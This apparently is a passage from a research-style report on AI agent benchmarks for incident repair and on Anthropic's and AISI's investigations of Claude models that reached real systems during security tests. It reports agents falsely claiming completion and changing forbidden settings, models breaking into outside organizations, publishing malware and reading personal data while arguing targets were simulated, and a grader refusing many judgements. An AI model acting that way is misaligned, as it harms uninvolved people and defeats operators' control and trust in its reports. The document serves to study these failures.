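All of these methods except Runbook used Kimi K2.5. Runbook matches each alert to a fixed action, such as a restart. It beat every language-model method except Keep-agent, which groups most alerts by fixed rules and then calls the model once per turn. In the main comparison of ten methods, only three faults earned full credit, and Keep-agent handled all three. ORBIT's whole score came from sorting alerts.

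The low repair rates partly reflect the test's design. Keep-agent's median successful repair took about eight minutes, longer than many faults lasted. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models. A diagnosis had to match one of the accepted names exactly, so some agents may not have received credit for faults they located.

Even so, some repairs failed because the agent took too long to choose the right action. When a program had a bad version label, Claude Code identified the right program but first made two useless configuration changes and tried a patch that the safety rules rejected. It then made the correct fix by returning the program to its previous version, but this was only two minutes before the test software removed the fault, too late for the repair to count. Keep-agent faced the same kind of fault in another run and reversed the change within three minutes.

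### How performance changed over the run

The agents linked alerts to incidents about as well late in the run as early on. Keep-agent continued to locate faults well, while OpenSRE's success rate fell from 29% to 20%. With Kimi K2.5, no method had repaired more than 6% of the faults at any point.

As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports without investigating much more. ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per turn, while its lookups rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. By the last ten minutes, only two of the methods using Kimi K2.5 averaged at least one attempted change per turn.

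ReAct did much better in shorter runs, repairing half of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. But the five faults stayed active until the end of the run, so the agent also had more time to repair each one.

It is harder to tell whether agents made the service worse. Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic failed or was slow, as a percentage of the amount in a run where no agent acted. The figure for Codex with Kimi K2.5 was 132%, which suggests that users would have been better off without it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, it was 86%. But ORBIT's figures with the two models were 93% and 99% even though it changed nothing, so some of the variation is chance. The score itself also depends heavily on which faults occur. ReAct's score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three fault schedules for the same application.

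### Whether old notes mislead the agent

An agent in *SRE-Marathon* can still see alerts from faults that ended long ago, so it could try to repair something that is no longer broken. When Keep-agent ran on Kimi K2.5, 46% of its actions targeted programs with no active fault. Some of these actions may have been late responses to old alerts, and others may have come from wrong diagnoses. Tian and colleagues did not separate these causes, test the same agent with and without its notes, or measure whether an earlier repair misled an agent later.

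The agents also stored their history differently. Codex continued one long conversation, while Claude Code started a new one each time and read notes it had written. Keep-agent left every incident open, so a new fault in the same program was added to the old incident. This could easily mix old evidence with new, but Keep-agent still scored highest.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of coding agents on 150 cases with corrupted stored records, such as a note that a protected branch of the code was unprotected. An ordinary agent handled 38.7% of the cases correctly, compared with 93.3% when a program made the agent verify the records that affected its action. In service operation, *Diviner* (2026) warns that a full report of a past incident can bias an agent towards the earlier cause.

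Saved experience can also help. In *OpsMem* (2026), an agent diagnosed 120 incidents in sequence, and saving what it learned increased the number of exact diagnoses by nine. Li and colleagues' self-defining operator writes a repair guide after each incident, along with a small program that checks the live system for signs of the same fault. This cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52% on an extended version of SREGym. The program suggests a guide only when current evidence fits it, which should reduce the risk of wrongly reusing an old diagnosis, but some risk remains because similar symptoms can have unrelated causes.

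### Staying healthy under load

Incident-Arena, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether a repair lasts after the agent reports that it has finished. Its 20 tasks use a team chat service, business software and an online shop. Simulated users send requests throughout, and the agent has an hour. To pass, the agent must keep the service healthy under this traffic, make a repair that survives a restart, and leave settings outside a permitted list unchanged.

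The table gives pass@1, averaged over each model's reasoning settings.

| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% |

With only 20 tasks, the order of the top two is uncertain. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

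In a separate step, four models examined recordings of the runs for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to judge 696 of the 3,000 recordings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined none. These refusals did not affect the pass rates, and the failure categories do not include refusals to do the work. The next table counts each failed run once, under the first rule it broke.

| Reason for failure | Approximate share |
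|---|---|
| Ran out of time or steps before reporting completion | 16% |
| Changed a setting outside the permitted list | 22% |
| Left the fault or its damage in place | 9% |
| Made a repair that did not last | 27% |
| Reported completion before the service was healthy | 24% |
| Other | 3% |

(The failure analysis counts 1,948 failed runs, while the pass rates imply 1,861, so the shares are rough.)

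In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of these runs passed. Of the 672 failures, 340 happened because the service had not recovered, either because a queue was still draining, as in the retry example, or because the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent didn't clean up. Another 329 runs broke a safety rule, for instance because the agent set a limit correctly and later raised it too far.

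Agents that reported completion within two minutes of the full repair passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. The benchmark's developers conclude that agents should check the service under load and leave a working fix alone. The advice is sensible, but these figures support it only weakly. An agent that sees continuing problems has good reason to keep working, so the failing repair may have caused the long delay.

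A single check can mislead an agent when a fault keeps returning. In a separate test, a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault because a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. Unlike the agent in *STT-Arena* that never checked its vaccine delivery, these agents did verify the result, but the output they read, though correct, was out of date within a second. In the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

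### Three definitions of a successful repair

The three benchmarks count different things as success:

| Benchmark | When a repair counts | What happens if the agent causes other harm |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system has recovered | The repair fails if the system is unhealthy |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptom stays away until the test software removes the fault, or the faulty part is correct again | A separate measure records it, and only forbidden actions lower the score |
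| Incident-Arena | The service stays healthy under load and after a restart | The run fails if the agent breaks a safety rule |

In SREGym, a language model also scores the diagnosis separately by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it. In *SRE-Marathon*, a repair earns credit only if the agent has also linked the alerts and located the fault. An agent that happens to fix a service by restarting it, without locating the fault, can therefore get credit for the repair in SREGym but not in *SRE-Marathon*.

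A restart that hides a fault for ten minutes could pass *SRE-Marathon*'s repair check, because the test software may remove the fault before the symptom returns. Incident-Arena would fail the same restart if the symptom returned during its checks. Benchmarks that look only at alerts are even easier to pass. Clark and colleagues report that a script that only restarts programs repeatedly can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark.

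The time limits differ too. GPT-6 Astra had an hour for each Incident-Arena task, while the agents in *SRE-Marathon* had at most 12 minutes for each fault and usually had to handle several others at the same time.

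## Four security tests in which live evidence contradicted the prompt

Incident-Arena's users are simulated, so a bad repair harms nobody. In seven runs of security tests, Claude models acted on real systems belonging to outside organizations. Anthropic had told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a much longer analysis of the first three.

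| Model | What it did outside the test | How it described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered one company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one organization's systems and downloaded files | Simulated, and later real | It stopped by itself |
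| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company's application, then copied and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It reached its token limit |

Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The models kept looking for the flag throughout, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did.

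The static context contained a false statement about the network and did not specify which systems the model was allowed to touch. Like the false tickets in network diagnosis, the statement had never been true, so it was not stale. Unlike the tickets, it came from the people running the test and concerned the whole setting.

### The same outputs with and without the history

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. Some 50 actions later, it wrote in its reasoning that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". If so, it reasoned, its plan would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as evidence that the environment was staged. The date was correct, but the model presumably expected an earlier one because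 its training data ended before then.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system at all, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each live output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only three outputs that way, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three is far less than 1% of 1,881, so these percentages presumably cover a subset of about 270 outputs.)

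The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. But this explains little of the gap, because when the model did take a position during the run, it still called more than 98% of the outputs simulated.

The copies also had not read the statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts this statement should need more evidence before it calls an output real, especially since security exercises often imitate real systems closely, but it should not need unlimited evidence. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that the network is simulated, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. After seven such outputs, the odds are 128 to 99 in favor of a real network. This calculation overstates the evidence by treating the outputs as independent,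 since one very good simulation could produce them all, but Mythos 5 saw far more than seven.

The model's answers about whether its actions might affect real systems also became less accurate as the run went on. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model this question. The figures below are approximate.

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged a possible real effect |
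|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to its plan (action 70) | 88% |
| Up to action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| After the first compaction (action 870), including when it published the software | Near 0% |
| Just after the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40% |

The prompt stayed the same while evidence of a real network accumulated, so trust in the prompt cannot by itself explain this decline. The jump came after the second compaction, in which the harness replaced the history with a summary. The model's stated view of its situation changed although the situation had not. The summary may have left out some of the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, but Anthropic did not test this.

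Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when Anthropic's question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

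Anthropic also looked for doubts inside the model with a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into short written explanations. For 44 of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool's explanation described the environment as real. These explanations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

### Replays with edited evidence

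A model's answers to questions may differ from what drives its actions, so Anthropic also used replays. It restarted Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the recorded run, edited the preceding text, and let it continue for five turns. Another Claude model wrote the tool outputs.

One set of replays began at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The researchers added cues to the latest output, such as certificate details suggesting that the network was real or that it was simulated.

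| Cues in the latest output | Model stated that the target might be real | Model acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None added | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real network | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The cues changed what the model stated but had no clear effect on what it did. In replays that started at action 58, before the model had done any harm, it acted outside the test environment 74–89% of the time, again with no clear difference between the cues. In one replay, it wrote that the site was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

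The researchers then added one line to the output, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not an imitation. Mythos 5 never continued with its original action after reading this line, but in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5 had therefore treated "might be real" very differently from "is real". It seems to have needed near-certainty before it changed course, whereas an agent that weighed the possible harm would have stopped long before it was certain. Yet the model does not seem indifferent to harm, because an indifferent agent would have ignored the line.

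### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

Anthropic next inserted a user message that limited Mythos 5 to the hosts, services and accounts named in its task. It varied how far the message was from a point where the model was about to do something harmful.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
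| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic saw the same pattern in the runs of Opus 4.7 and the internal model. It suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity leads it to keep going despite the instruction. This would also help explain why coding harnesses such as OpenDev put reminders at the end of the context.

The experiment does not show that a reminder would stop working after three turns in a real run. The turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, in which the model had received no reminder, so the edited context showed a model that had read an instruction and ignored it three times. In a real run, the model would probably have stopped as soon as the message arrived. The experiment also can't distinguish the effect of momentum from that of distance, because Anthropic did not report a version with unrelated text between the reminder and the action.

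Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) asks testing partners to state in every prompt what is in scope and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Live output can show that a claim is false, but an instruction still applies when the agent finds an open connection. It is less clear whether the agent would still follow an instruction from the start of the prompt 1,800 actions later, though the instruction might at least prevent the first step past the limit, before the agent has built up momentum.

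### A model that tested its surroundings

The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, did much more to find out where it was. Partway through its run, the exercise shut down its target machine, which had a 24-hour limit. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether it was real. Some evidence pointed to a simulation, including a missing well-known public resource and some implausibly fast replies. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

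This model also interpreted the evidence with a bias, though a milder one. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real network, while the model in the run had judged 31% to be signs of a real network, 38% signs of a simulation and 24% ambiguous. The comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because this model was actively considering the question. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

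It then assumed neighboring systems were exercises meant for other players and entered one of them. Hundreds of actions later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism because this model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop on its own.

The replays made that look more like luck. They began where the model had originally stopped, and they ran for up to ten actions.

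| Change to the replay | Model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fake company name or other fake details | 0% |
| Its reasoning began with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning began by stating that the environment was simulated | 0% |
| Its reasoning began by stating that the environment was real | 100% |

The company's name had an effect, but it was rarely enough to make the model stop. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it instead settled on an interpretation and kept it, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

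The model's stated principles were also a poor guide to its behavior. Anthropic asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

Telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty worked much better. When Anthropic added this instruction, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic added it later, after the model had started debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

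The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it then looked for other targets. Unlike the agents in *STT-Arena*'s impossible tasks, it had no way to end the run by reporting the problem.

### A real company that seemed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After about 1,800 actions on its practice target without finding the flag, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the website and its users were real, but assumed they belonged to the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network.

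Anthropic questioned the model at several points in the attack. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. On average, it estimated a 25% chance that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. It went ahead without checking, and in replays its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

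Evidence about permission should therefore have made a difference to Opus 4.7, but more evidence that the company was real should not have. Anthropic tested the effects of both kinds of evidence.

| Text added to the replay | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as changing data or scanning | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
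| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result closely matches that prediction and shows why the same correction would not work for every model. A line stating that the site was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5's original action, but it would have given Opus 4.7 no new information.

### Four explanations

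Anthropic's account changed over six weeks. In July, it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and argued that the false prompt had led the models to treat real systems as simulated, which was arguably reasonable. By August 31, it still held that the set-up had contributed, but it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it conceded that its July report had relied too heavily on the models' own statements to describe their beliefs.

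Anthropic has not reported rerunning the exercises with a correct prompt, which would be the most direct test of the July explanation. A rough substitute comes from a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. This kind of behavior therefore probably does not require a false claim of isolation, though the claim may still have made it more likely. Many of Claude's training environments really are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in a simulation when in doubt.

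The comparison between outputs in and out of context is the main evidence for biased reading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own incident, examines the model's arguments. Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a public software project, who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated replays, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too.

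The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared. This one-sidedness is partly to be expected, since the person was real and arguments that the person was real would mostly have been sound. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models.

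Momentum and biased reading are hard to separate. The reminder experiment is the most direct evidence for momentum, but a model that keeps going because it has already started may also produce arguments for continuing. Either could explain why the share of answers that acknowledged real effects fell.

The replays with cues are evidence about indifference to harm, and AISI's results look worse than Anthropic's. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 cues to the summary in the model's context, each suggesting or stating that the person was real and unconnected with the test. With about four cues, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. After they added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

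This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which one line always stopped Mythos 5's original action. But the two studies used different incidents, and AISI let the model continue for up to 50 turns, compared with five in Anthropic's. Position may also matter, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work, where Mythos 5 could more easily overlook it. Neither study tested the same factual statement in different positions, so this is a guess.

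Anthropic found no single cause in its training data. In simulated tests, a version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training reasoned with less bias, with a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4 for the released model. Alignment training can include impossible tasks that reward the model for stopping, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out some of these exercises.

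It also lists several limits to its methods:

- The models' written reasoning may omit things, and small changes to a question can change the answer.
- A replay keeps the earlier part of the run, so the model may continue harmful behavior that is already in its context.
- Language models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages.

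The sample is also very small. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth, which involved models trained months apart, and it did not run the replay experiments on the Opus 4.6 incident.

### Newer models and the outside investigation

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

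| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady trend. The improvement is clearer in another Anthropic test, where the model could complete the coding tasks only by probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

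Anthropic also gave newer models the recorded incidents and sampled their next turn. Mythos 5.1 declined to continue about 75–85% of the time in each of the three incidents. Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never did in the internal model's incident, where it did no better than the model that had caused the harm.

The capture-the-flag rates are hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test software was also designed to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates.

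Newer models could look safer than they are if they behave better when they suspect a test. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, although it stated in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated.

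Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. It has published two other assessments of Anthropic since September, which are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report from August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.
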